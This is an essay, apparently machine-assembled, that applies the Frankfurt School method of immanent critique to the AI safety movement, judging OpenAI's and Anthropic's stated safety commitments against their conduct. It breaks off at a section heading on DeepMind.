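# Immanent critique of AI safety: judging the movement by its own stated ideals

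## What is AI safety, and what has it promised?

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from future systems more capable than the people who make them. Many people in the field think such systems could kill everyone. Some of them helped found, fund and staff the companies that now build the most powerful AI. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, announced its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its signatories include Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who then ran Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories and noted that the leaders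 were warning about technology "they were building".

The puzzle remained in 2026. In July of that year, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reported that senior executives of competing companies were among the signatories. The signatories explained that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was then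 winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Immanent critique, a method of the Frankfurt School of social theorists, judges a practice by its own standards, including some that its members have not fully acknowledged. Its purpose is to change both the practice and its members' understanding of what they are doing. An immanent critique of AI safety cannot settle whether AI is dangerous, and it must first establish what people in the field promised and in what words.

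### The field and its vocabulary

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides AI safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people notice misuse, hidden functions or unexpected goals. Alignment research deals with hazards in the model itself, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power, and systemic safety research deals with hazards around it, such as malicious use. Many people use "alignment research" a little more broadly, for any work that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more.

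Hendrycks and Mazeika define an existential risk as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. In many industries, people accept the remaining risk once reliability reaches a certain level. Hendrycks and Mazeika deny that any such level exists for existential risks, because even one permanent failure is intolerable. They count reliability in "nines". A process that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90 per cent is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. In a simple model where catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, one more nine makes permanent failure ten times less likely and the average lifetime of civilisation ten times longer. This helps to explain why people in the field speak of caution in such strong terms, and why outsiders feel entitled to hold them to it.

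A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. The word "lab" is somewhat flattering for these companies, which Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes as businesses with profit motives and close ties to some of the richest corporations in the world.

Around and inside these companies stand several groups that disagree about a good deal:

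- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the nonprofit of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings from about 2000 onwards gave rise to modern alignment research.
- Academics such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a centre at Berkeley in 2016, carried the subject to mainstream researchers.
- Effective altruist funders belong to a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money; the best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder.
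- Lab safety teams study the models that their own employers build and sell.
- Pause campaigners want to halt or slow the development of the most powerful systems; the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter to that effect in 2023.
- Government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, give states some expertise of their own in testing AI.

People move easily between these organisations. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, and later became head of safety at the US government's centre. Still, a promise by one group does not automatically bind another, so the texts below apply mainly to the organisations that wrote them.

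### Differential progress

Much of what these groups profess shares one strategic idea, which Bostrom first proposed as "differential technological development". He offered it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole, arguing that because technology can either raise or lower risk, the sensible response is to treat technologies differently according to their effects. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, quotes his 2019 wording, which calls for people to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" as well as to accelerate beneficial ones. The later and more general term is differential progress, which EA Forum's *Differential progress* defines as hastening progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it. For AI, this means advancing safety faster than capabilities.

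The same piece of work often advances both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a researcher who wants a better score on some measure of safety, and who could either raise that score alone or raise it by making the model more capable in general. They call the unwanted gain in capability a "capabilities externality". Its overall effect on safety is unclear, since greater capability can either help or harm safety. They propose judging research by whether it improves the balance between safety and capabilities or, loosely speaking, their ratio. If a hypothetical technique raised safety by 10 per cent and capabilities by 20 per cent, safety would improve but the ratio would fall by about 8 per cent, since 1.1 divided by 1.2 is roughly 0.92.

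Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so this calculation can't actually be done. Hendrycks and Mazeika instead recommend that researchers measure how much a method advances its safety goal, then separately measure its effect on ordinary performance, such as accuracy at classifying images. They give anomaly detection, the ability to flag unfamiliar inputs, as a case where this test works. Anomaly detection tends to improve with general accuracy, but researchers have also found ways to improve it without making the model much more accurate. Truthfulness is harder to separate from capability, because a model can become more truthful either by knowing more, which is a capability gain, or by reporting its beliefs and uncertainty more honestly. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to concentrate on honesty and calibration.

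To meet the ideal of differential progress, an organisation has to show that its activities, taken together, favour safety over capability by more than would have happened anyway. Doing a great deal of safety research does not by itself show this.

### What OpenAI professed

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that would advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make a financial return. The founders hoped to build an institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's appeal against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes Altman explaining the nonprofit form in the same terms in 2017, when he said he wanted to be accountable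 only to "humanity as a whole".

One sentence of the announcement exists in two versions. On OpenAI's own site, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the copy of the press release that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted the same day for the Future of Life Institute, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". Perhaps someone edited the page later, or perhaps OpenAI issued two wordings at the start. We can't tell from the texts alone, so the missing word doesn't prove a change of heart. But including "safely" changes the ideal by making safety a limit on how widely to spread the technology. Either way, safety was part of OpenAI's official purpose in those years. Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's filings and found that those for 2016 and 2017 included the wish to "help the world build safe AI technology".

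OpenAI's 2018 Charter is more exact. It states the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that result. It promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and said its primary fiduciary duty (in law, a duty to put someone else's interests first) was to humanity.

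The Charter's best-known clause appears under long-term safety. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Case-by-case agreements would set the details, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

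Two other passages in the Charter get less attention. In one, OpenAI claimed that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". In the other, it expected that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, so anyone who complains that the company later became secretive has a better case from the 2015 announcement than from the Charter.

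OpenAI has continued to make promises. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) called it important that efforts like OpenAI's submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the most advanced efforts agree, at some point, to limit how fast they increase computing power. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the Charter's clause on assisting a rival, though the Charter was still on the company's site in June. Altman made a related statement, that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he named no one to whom OpenAI would yield. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder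 Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### What Anthropic professed

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the company's stated purpose as "building systems that people can rely on" and producing research about AI's opportunities and risks. Felstead groups this with similar declarations from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and observes that all four companies have a strong incentive to beat their competitors.

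The fullest early account of the strategy is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023). Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, so it was necessary to "err on the side of caution". A key goal was to "differentially accelerate" safety work, which is another way of describing differential progress.

Anthropic then had to explain why a cautious organisation should build powerful models at all. It argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from judging its own answers against written principles. Anthropic also said that researchers need to see how safety methods behave as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the convincing evidence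 will have to come from large models. In the same passage, it acknowledged the risk that research motivated by safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said "We must make every effort" to avoid this.

Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It added that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but had put safety research ahead of public release, deploying Claude only after the gap between it and publicly available systems had narrowed. Anthropic was describing a publishing policy and one example of restraint in releasing a model, not promising never to build the most capable model in the world. But its reason for not publishing also applies to selling AI products, since that can speed up the field too.

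Anthropic also described three possible worlds, in which making advanced AI safe is easy, difficult but achievable, or essentially impossible. In the last case, its task would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that institutions could prevent anyone from developing dangerous systems. Since the pessimistic world might look like the optimistic one until very late, Anthropic wrote that it should always act as if it might be in the pessimistic one, unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Anthropic also announced a plan to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond certain capability thresholds only if safety standards could be met. This plan led to its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year.

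In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei restated the founding theory as a "Race to the Top". On this theory, a company that builds AI carefully attracts good staff, who tell the firms they turned down why they chose it, and those firms then copy the practice. He argued that Anthropic could thereby make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic. He conceded that this works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

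### Four kinds of ideal

Some of these statements describe a world the organisation wants, some restrict how it may act, some commit it to a specific step, and some are forecasts about what will work.

| Kind of ideal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate aim | AGI that benefits all of humanity | AI's benefits for the world, at greatly reduced risk |
| Limit on conduct | Avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | Err on the side of caution; avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology |
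| Specific commitment | Stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Go past capability thresholds only if safety standards are met (a plan in 2023) |
| Strategic prediction | Advocacy alone will not be enough; OpenAI must be at the cutting edge | Safety research needs frontier models; a careful leader will pull others upward |

An organisation can fail to achieve its ultimate aim without being at fault. OpenAI might work faithfully for decades and still see AGI benefit only a few, through bad luck or other people's choices. It would be at fault if it dropped the aim while still professing it, most obviously by treating its own success as the goal. The Charter offers a fair test of this, since OpenAI wrote in it that helping others achieve the aim would count as success. But aims this broad are hard to enforce. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told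 Fortune that the current missions of OpenAI's foundation and company do not explicitly mention safety, which makes it difficult to hold their boards accountable for it.

A limit on conduct applies whatever the outcome, so a lab that professes caution and then takes a reckless gamble has broken its own limit even if nothing goes wrong. But most of the limits above are loose. "Unduly", "every effort" and "err on the side of caution" leave a company a lot of room, and a critic has to show that its conduct falls outside any reasonable reading of the words. The newest limit is the loosest so far. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie or who would check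 that labs keep to it.

Failure to keep a specific commitment is a breach, the plainest fault of the four and the easiest for outsiders to check, but whether a breach has occurred depends on the commitment's conditions. OpenAI's promise to assist another project takes effect only if that project shares its values, cares about safety and is close to AGI before OpenAI is, and the Charter names no outside judge of whether these conditions are met. Continuing to compete is therefore not in itself a breach. An organisation can also withdraw a commitment openly, which is different from breaking it. The withdrawal should then be judged by whether the original reason for the commitment still holds. If the risk of a late race without time for precautions was a good reason for the clause in 2018, a critic may ask why it would be a weaker reason now. Altman addressed such changes in his 2026 principles,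 promising that OpenAI will be open about "when, how, and why" its principles change.

A strategic prediction can turn out false even if everyone who made it was honest and careful. Relying on it becomes a fault when people had good evidence against it at the time, or held on to it after such evidence emerged. Self-interest matters too, because a forecast that an organisation must build powerful AI is convenient for people who want to build it. In 2023, Anthropic's staff acknowledged a related problem, that their work on AI might have biased them towards expecting rapid progress.

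The predictions matter more than any other part of these texts because they are used to justify building frontier models in pursuit of a cautious aim. If they are wrong, a company could keep every specific commitment and still work against its own purpose. Some people in the field criticized them early on. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote in 2022 that advancing capabilities did not seem necessary for safety research, because there were already plenty of neglected problems to work on and safety researchers could wait for others to build better models. They replied to teams who believed that their pure motives obliged them to race ahead, writing that a lasting lead was "highly dubious" and that extra resources for safety research might reduce risk more.

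Later events have given both sides some support. Amodei argued in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach much about alignment, while current models are a rich source of insight. If he is right, safety researchers did need more capable systems to study. That does not mean a safety-minded company had to build them, which was the point Hendrycks and Mazeika disputed. Amodei also says the time to slow down has now come, and his company is one of those that brought it closer.

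## What is immanent critique, and how does it differ from other criticism?

Suppose the leaders of a frontier lab sign a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, and a few months later the lab starts training its largest model yet. Some critics would think the training run wrong whatever the lab had said, while others would object that it contradicts the lab's own warning. In *What is Immanent Critique?*, the philosopher Titus Stahl (2013) calls criticism external when it applies an outside standard and internal when it holds people to their own beliefs. He argues that immanent critique differs from both.

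Stahl discusses social critique, which targets a practice, an institution or a custom. Friends who complain that a man is late because he is disorganised are criticising only him, but if he is late because nobody in their circle arrives on time, they would be criticising a custom. Stahl also concentrates on critics who hope to persuade. These critics need the people they criticise to accept the standard and to treat their failure to meet it as a reason to change, so it matters a good deal where the standard comes from.

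### One training run, three criticisms

An external critic of the lab might hold that no private company may expose people to a risk of death without their consent. This principle doesn't come from the AI industry, and the critic could apply it to a lab that had never mentioned safety. But the lab's staff could reject it, replying that everybody imposes small risks on strangers, by driving for instance, and that nobody could collect consent from eight billion people. The critic then has to defend the principle by moral argument. Stahl sees two difficulties with external criticism. Its critics seem to claim knowledge of an objective moral truth, and even if they have it, people inside a practice may ask why such a distant standard should concern them more than their own. These difficulties make the criticism harder to prove and less likely to persuade, but they don't make it false, and people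 whom a catastrophe would kill don't have to wait for the lab to agree with them.

An internal critic starts from a norm that the lab already accepts. The extinction statement is a poor choice because it calls for making the risk a global priority but contains no promise about who may train what. A conditional promise works better, such as Anthropic's 2023 plan to go beyond certain capability thresholds only if it could meet safety standards. If the lab had made such a promise, the critic would check whether the new model crosses a threshold and whether the lab ran the tests. If the lab had skipped the tests, the critic could prove the inconsistency without a moral theory.

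The lab can easily restore consistency by dropping its promise instead of running the tests. This is one of Stahl's reasons for thinking internal critique is weak, since a mismatch between conduct and belief does not show which of them should change. His example of internal criticism is aimed at a country whose foreign-policy makers see themselves as defenders of human rights but whose policies disregard those rights. The policy makers could become consistent by admitting that they do not care about human rights. Another of Stahl's reasons is that people can do great harm without contradicting themselves. A lab that claimed to value only speed would pass the internal critic's test. Sometimes people also behave better than the principles they profess, and acting consistently with those principles would make matters worse.

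An immanent critic also starts inside the practice, but looks at what people do as well as what they profess, and asks what their actions commit them to. Suppose the lab's leaders defend the training run with an argument that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used to defend building powerful models, that a safety-minded organisation has to work at the frontier. On this reasoning, a more alarming forecast of AI's dangers strengthens the case for building the next model. Suppose the same leaders also criticise a rival for releasing a model without adequate tests. Their criticism relies on the norm that whoever creates a danger owes the people exposed to it some proof of safety, though they have never stated this norm about themselves. The critic can argue that it covers their own training run. Meeting the norm would require someone outside the lab to see the evidence and be able to stop the run,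 because the staff's confidence in their work would not be enough.

If the critic is right, the lab should change its conduct, and its staff should also change how they see themselves. Instead of seeing their lab as the careful party whose presence makes the race safer, they would have to see it as one of the parties that owe the public proof. Stahl's definition of immanent critique includes both aims. Immanent critics evaluate the behaviour that makes up a practice and its members' explicit understanding of it, using standards that are in some sense internal to the practice, and they try to transform both. The staff could answer that the norm they apply to rivals is narrower and forbids only conduct that adds to the total danger, which they deny doing. The argument would then be about what their own judgements commit them to, and pointing to a written promise would not settle it.

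### From Hegel to Adorno

The idea goes back to a puzzle about testing knowledge that the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel raised in the introduction to *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). An examiner needs a standard, but at the start of an enquiry no standard has yet been justified. If he brings his own, the people he examines need not accept it. Hegel answered that anyone who claims to know something already distinguishes between the thing as it is and the thing as he takes it to be. He therefore has his own standard and can compare his knowledge with it, while the philosopher only has to watch.

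When the comparison fails, the person first tries to correct his beliefs about the object. But his idea of the object depended on those beliefs, so it changes too, and the standard changes with it. Hegel concluded that such an examination tests the criterion as well as the knowledge. For example, teachers at a school may believe that exam marks show how much pupils have learned. They drill the pupils and the marks go up, but then they discover that their best pupils can't use the mathematics on an unfamiliar problem. The teachers will probably change their lessons, and they will also stop thinking that learning is what exams measure. They reached this new standard through the failure of the old one rather than being given it by someone else, and it corrects a particular fault in the old one. This is why Hegel denied that such a failure leaves people with nothing.

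Hegel's account works best if a practice is coherent in the way an argument is and improves over time as people find better justifications for it. Stahl points out that Karl Marx accepted neither assumption. Marx thought that social practices reflect domination and are divided between groups with opposed interests. In his view, one group usually succeeds in presenting its own view of a practice as an impartial description.

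But Marx kept the idea of starting from within. In September 1843, he wrote to Arnold Ruge, with whom he was planning a journal, that they should discover the new world by criticising the old one. He had no patience with reformers who arrived with finished systems, such as Étienne Cabet, whose book described a communist utopia. Marx wanted instead to develop new principles for the world from its existing ones.

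Marx's example was a German dispute over whether political assemblies should represent citizens or estates, the old social ranks. He advised critics to support representation, because a large party already wanted it, and then to show what that demand really involved, which in his view was the rule of human beings in place of the rule of private property. A party that followed this reasoning would have to go beyond its own programme, so that "its victory is also its defeat". This critic accepts the party's principle and carries it further than the party intended, whereas an internal critic would have stopped once the party had its parliament.

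In the same year Marx added that a critic must explain why contradictions arise, which many critics still fail to do. In a passage from his *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right* that Stahl quotes at length, he complains about "vulgar criticism", which only finds contradictions everywhere. He compares it to dismissing the Christian Trinity by pointing out that one is not three. A proper critic would explain how people came to believe in the Trinity, and likewise why a constitution contains the contradictions it does. Marx's main target in the book is Hegel, who had seen that the modern state had become separated from civil society, the sphere of private and economic life, and presented an assembly of estates as the link between them. Marx replied that Hegel had settled for the appearance of a solution, because the conflict would only continue inside the assembly. He thought a representative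 constitution was better, partly because it leaves the contradiction in plain view.

Vulgar criticism of the imaginary lab would put the signature beside the training run and invite people to laugh. A critic who took Marx's advice would have to explain why capable and perhaps sincere people keep arriving at this result. The cause might be competition, investors' expectations, or a theory in which every warning becomes a reason to build. The critic would also ask whether the lab's safety board resolves the conflict between caution and speed or is only where that conflict takes place.

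Explaining a contradiction doesn't show how to resolve it. Stahl argues that Marx, having given up Hegel's view that practices contain their own concepts, could show that a practice was inconsistent and had to be abandoned, but could not derive any specific improvement from that inconsistency. Marx relied on the working class to know what would be better, but the working class never became the unified agent this required.

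Max Horkheimer, who became director of the Institute for Social Research in the early 1930s, set out the Frankfurt School's programme in his 1937 essay "Traditional and Critical Theory". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), he objected to social scientists who take the existing order as given and regard their research as detached from practical interests, even though their categories help to keep that order in place. A critical theorist reflects on the conditions that produced his own theory and intends the theory to help change them. Horkheimer did not reject empirical research, and he wanted philosophers and social scientists to work together to abolish social injustice.

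Horkheimer's requirement also applies to critics of AI safety, since they are part of the situation they describe. Some write for publications that safety funders pay for, some work for competing companies, and some have built careers on doubting that AI is dangerous. None of this refutes what they write, but a critic who explains everyone else's views by their position should be ready to explain his own the same way.

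Theodor Adorno, Horkheimer's colleague, began from this discomfort. In "Cultural Criticism and Society", the essay that opens his *Prisms* (English edition 1967), he describes the critic of culture as its "salaried and honoured nuisance", who owes his discontent to the civilisation he complains about. He then compares two methods of criticism. A transcendent critic claims a position outside society and rejects its culture as a whole. Adorno thought this outside position was fictitious, though the approach looks more radical. He also thought such critics usually lack experience of what they are judging, and that their wish to wipe everything away leads them to favour whatever is cruder.

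An immanent critic, by contrast, takes a work or an idea seriously and asks whether it is what it claims to be. Adorno held that the untruth of an ideology lies in its "pretension to correspond to reality", not in the ideology itself. When immanent critics find a failure, they try to trace it to demands that nobody could satisfy together, rather than hurrying to blame the individual's psychology. They treat the impossible task as evidence about the society that set it. In the case of the lab, they would first ask whether anyone could both lead a race and keep it slow, and only then whether the chief executive is honest.

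Adorno did not think immanent critique was enough by itself. Somebody wholly absorbed in a culture could not criticise it, so even an immanent critic needs a little distance. Criticism is also only thought, and a person can describe a contradiction perfectly without changing it. Stahl questions Adorno's own standard. Adorno believed that modern society promises people autonomy but is built so that it can't keep the promise. The demand for autonomy then seems to come from people's experience of themselves rather than from any practice, so it is unclear why participants in a practice should accept it as a criticism of what they do there.

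### How can a practice contain a norm that nobody has stated?

Stahl's criticisms of Marx and Adorno point to a problem that every immanent critic shares. The critic claims that a practice contains a norm that its members neither consistently follow nor consciously accept. Stahl writes that any theory of immanent critique must explain what it means for such a norm to exist, how a critic can identify it, and why its existence gives anyone a reason to behave differently. These questions are hard for a critic who claims that the lab owes the public proof. If no document contains that norm and the staff don't act on it, the critic has to show where it exists, how he can tell it apart from his own preference, and why the staff should care about it.

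One group of answers holds that unstated norms are implied by ideals people already hold, and that critics find these norms by interpreting the ideals. The norms bind people because they remain committed to their ideals after learning that the ideals mean more than they had thought. The best-known representative of this approach is the American political theorist Michael Walzer. As Stahl presents him, Walzer regards social criticism as a continuation of the complaints that ordinary people make to one another in a shared moral language. Walzer also argues that such criticism can achieve something because people with power have to describe their arrangements as more attractive than they are, and critics can then use the description against them. For example, when a frontier lab announces that it exists to benefit humanity, critics can use those terms to criticize it.

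Stahl's main objection to Walzer is that his approach tends to collapse into conventionalism, the view that a norm means whatever most people in the community take it to mean. Members of a community disagree about what their norms are, and Walzer in effect accepts the dominant reading. Walzer also counts critics as justified only if they convince their audience, which rules out the possibility that a community might irrationally reject a good criticism. In a lab where nearly everyone believes that building the most powerful model is the cautious thing to do, a critic of Walzer's kind would have very little basis for objecting. Walzer also assumes a single moral foundation that everybody accepts, and it is doubtful whether AI safety has one.

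The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor offers tests for deciding between interpretations. In Stahl's summary, a new interpretation is an advance if it expresses the norms more richly, deals better with objections to the practice, or does more to keep the practice working. By these tests, a critic can be right when the majority is wrong. But a community may not accept the tests. Its members might prefer the interpretation most faithful to what their predecessors intended, and Taylor would need a further norm to show that they were mistaken.

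This could happen with OpenAI, which encouraged publication in 2015 but expected less of it in its 2018 Charter. One interpreter could treat the founders' words as authoritative and call the later secrecy a betrayal of the promise to benefit everyone. Another could see the secrecy as a more mature understanding of the same promise, because publishing dangerous methods benefits nobody. Taylor's tests would resolve this disagreement only among people who already agreed to use them.

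A second group of theorists looks for norms in how people deal with one another rather than in their stated ideals. Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the Frankfurt School's second generation, took this route because he thought the middle classes had grown so cynical about their own ideals that critics could no longer appeal to those ideals and expect agreement. Stahl, in *Habermas and the Project of Immanent Critique* (2013), observes that this worry affects only critics who depend on professed ideals. For them it is serious, because a lab could protect itself from their criticism by professing less. The current mission statements of OpenAI's foundation and company already omit safety.

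Habermas turned to communication, arguing that people who try to convince rather than manipulate one another have to accept certain rules, even if they have never thought about them. They may not arbitrarily exclude speakers or arguments, and they must frame their practical demands with everyone's interests in view. So if the lab's leaders gave the public reasons for a training run, they would take on a duty to hear objections. But as Stahl notes, these norms determine what counts as acceptable discussion, not what people should agree on. A critic could use them against a lab that silenced its safety staff, but not against one that held a long and open debate and then trained the model anyway. In his larger criticism of society, Habermas argued that money and administrative power displace discussion in areas of life that depend on it. He judged this mostly by the damage it does to social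 integration, rather than directly by the norms of discussion.

Axel Honneth and Rahel Jaeggi, two later members of the tradition, wanted norms with more content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Honneth began with people's experience of disrespect, which leads them into struggles for recognition. He later interpreted modern legal, political and economic institutions as attempts to make individual freedom real, so people can appeal to freedom against the unfreedom that these institutions still contain. Jaeggi pays more attention to crises. She understands social progress as learning from the problems that arise within a form of life, and asks what prevents people from learning. Her question suits AI safety because the movement arose in response to a problem, and a critic can ask whether its members could notice and change course if their response were making the problem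 worse.

Some critics, including postcolonial theorists, object that anyone who treats existing institutions as a moral achievement will overlook the domination they were built on. Stahl instead objects that Habermas and Honneth examine a few kinds of practice where hidden norms are especially plausible, and never explain what it is for a norm to exist in a practice.

Stahl's own explanation starts from a problem that Ludwig Wittgenstein raised about following rules. Suppose an observer has a complete list of the training runs a lab has paused and those it has continued. The list will fit any number of rules, so past behaviour can't show which rule the lab follows. The staff might state their rule as "be cautious", but they would then need another rule for applying the word "cautious", and another for the words in that one. Feeling that a decision is right doesn't help either, because a decision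 can seem right without being right. Yet people do follow rules. Drawing on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, Stahl concludes that a norm exists in a community when each member recognises all the others as entitled to criticise him if he breaks it, even if nobody can put the norm into words.

Critics can therefore investigate who objects to what, and whose objections count. A critic of the lab would learn more from the minutes of a launch meeting than from the mission statement. If an engineer asks for another month of tests, for example, the critic could look at whether her colleagues treat this as a legitimate demand or as a sign that she doesn't understand the business.

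Critics may not like the norms they find in a practice. Stahl considers a community whose members profess equality between the sexes but, in practice, approve of treating women badly. On his account, discrimination is an immanent norm of that community. He accepts this, but replies that the norm gives members only a very weak reason, which moral reasons easily outweigh. Immanent critique can identify a community's norms, but it does not ensure that they are good. The same problem can arise in criticism of AI safety. If the staff of a lab that professes caution admire colleagues who ship early and sideline those who ask for delay, then the norm in their practice is speed. A critic who favors caution will need a separate argument for it, and that part of the criticism will be external.

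A related difficulty is who gets to interpret a norm, since participants in some practices have no standing to question the rules. Stahl suggests that industrial and service work may contain a built-in demand that managers justify how they organise it, but that workers never raise it because doing so does not count as part of the job. A critic who only observes accepted relations of authority could mistake this silence for consent. Stahl therefore distinguishes the rules that all participants accept from those that rest on domination or ideology. This helps with a lab's employees, but most of the people an AI disaster would harm do not work in any lab and play no part in its internal arguments. A lab's professed ideals are useful for criticism on behalf of these outsiders. By declaring in its Charter that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, OpenAI gave them a claim on its conduct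 that they could hardly have drawn from its daily practices.

In *Titus Stahl, Immanent Critique*, a review of Stahl's book, Procyshyn doubts that internal and immanent critique can be kept separate. He notes that Walzer and Taylor describe their own work as internal or constructive criticism, so Stahl assigns them a project they never adopted and then finds that they fail at it. He makes a similar complaint about Stahl's treatment of Habermas, who explicitly rejected immanent critique. These are fair objections to how Stahl reads other thinkers, but they are weaker objections to the distinction itself, which could be sound even if Stahl has misclassified some of those thinkers.

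The line between internal criticism and immanent critique is still blurred. A critic who extends Anthropic's reason for not publishing capabilities research to the products it sells has gone slightly beyond what Anthropic stated. One could call this criticism internal or immanent, and the choice would matter little. Immanent critique is easier to identify when members would not at first recognise the norm as theirs and would need an argument about their own conduct to persuade them.

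Procyshyn is more impressed by another idea in Stahl's book, which Stahl calls immanent metacritique. People may have the right values but build them into institutions in a way they could not rationally accept. In Procyshyn's phrase, they have put the right convictions into "the wrong practical vehicles". Someone could criticize AI safety this way without thinking anyone in the field is dishonest or its fears are exaggerated. The criticism would be that caution is the right conviction but a company that has to sell ever more capable models is the wrong vehicle for it.

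### Hypocrisy and tu quoque

Immanent critique differs from an accusation of hypocrisy. Someone who alleges hypocrisy claims that a person pretends to hold beliefs he doesn't hold, or demands from others what he excuses in himself, and proving this requires evidence about that person's mind. An immanent critic of the lab can assume that everyone who signed the extinction warning is terrified of extinction. The criticism concerns what the signatories' organisations do, what norms their work relies on, and why the result departs from what they want. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine replacing everyone in charge with perfectly sincere people. If the gap between aims and results would then close, hypocrisy was a good explanation. If the new leaders would soon be training the same models and giving the same speeches, the gap has another cause.

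The distinction matters because much comment on AI companies is about motive. When Karpf pointed out that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it, he gave readers a reason to be suspicious of Amodei, though Amodei's proposal could be a good one even if his motives were bad. The observation becomes part of an immanent critique only if somebody also shows how a leading company's idea of caution depends on its lead, and what its staff would have to give up to hold that idea without the lead.

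Tu quoque, Latin for "you too", is the mistake of rejecting a claim because the person who makes it doesn't live by it. A doctor who smokes is still right that smoking causes cancer. Likewise, nobody can infer from the lab's new training run that AI is safe. The conduct of the lab's leaders is evidence only of how firmly they believe their own warnings. It should reduce the confidence of someone who accepts the danger purely on their authority, but it has no bearing on the technical arguments. Labs can make the same mistake, for instance by replying to a critic that she uses their chatbot every day, when her criticism may be correct even if she is inconsistent.

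An immanent critic treats the ideal as a serious reason to change the conduct, whereas someone who commits this fallacy uses the conduct to discredit the ideal. Like Hegel, the critic allows that the people who hold the ideal may have to revise it once they see where it has led them.

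## What part did safety advocates play in founding and funding the labs?

The charge that AI safety has worked against its own ideals rests on the historical claim that people who held those ideals did much to create the companies they now worry about. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023) gives the popular version, in which the people most afraid of AI decided they should be the ones to build it. This account fits only some of the founders, and it leaves out the safety advocates who funded the labs or went to work for them.

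Safety advocates' contributions to the labs varied widely in importance. A contribution was necessary if, without it, the lab would never have existed or would have appeared years later. Other contributions only made a lab stronger or quicker, and some made almost no difference. These classifications can't be tested, because they depend on judgements about what else the founders could have done.

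### DeepMind and its ethics board

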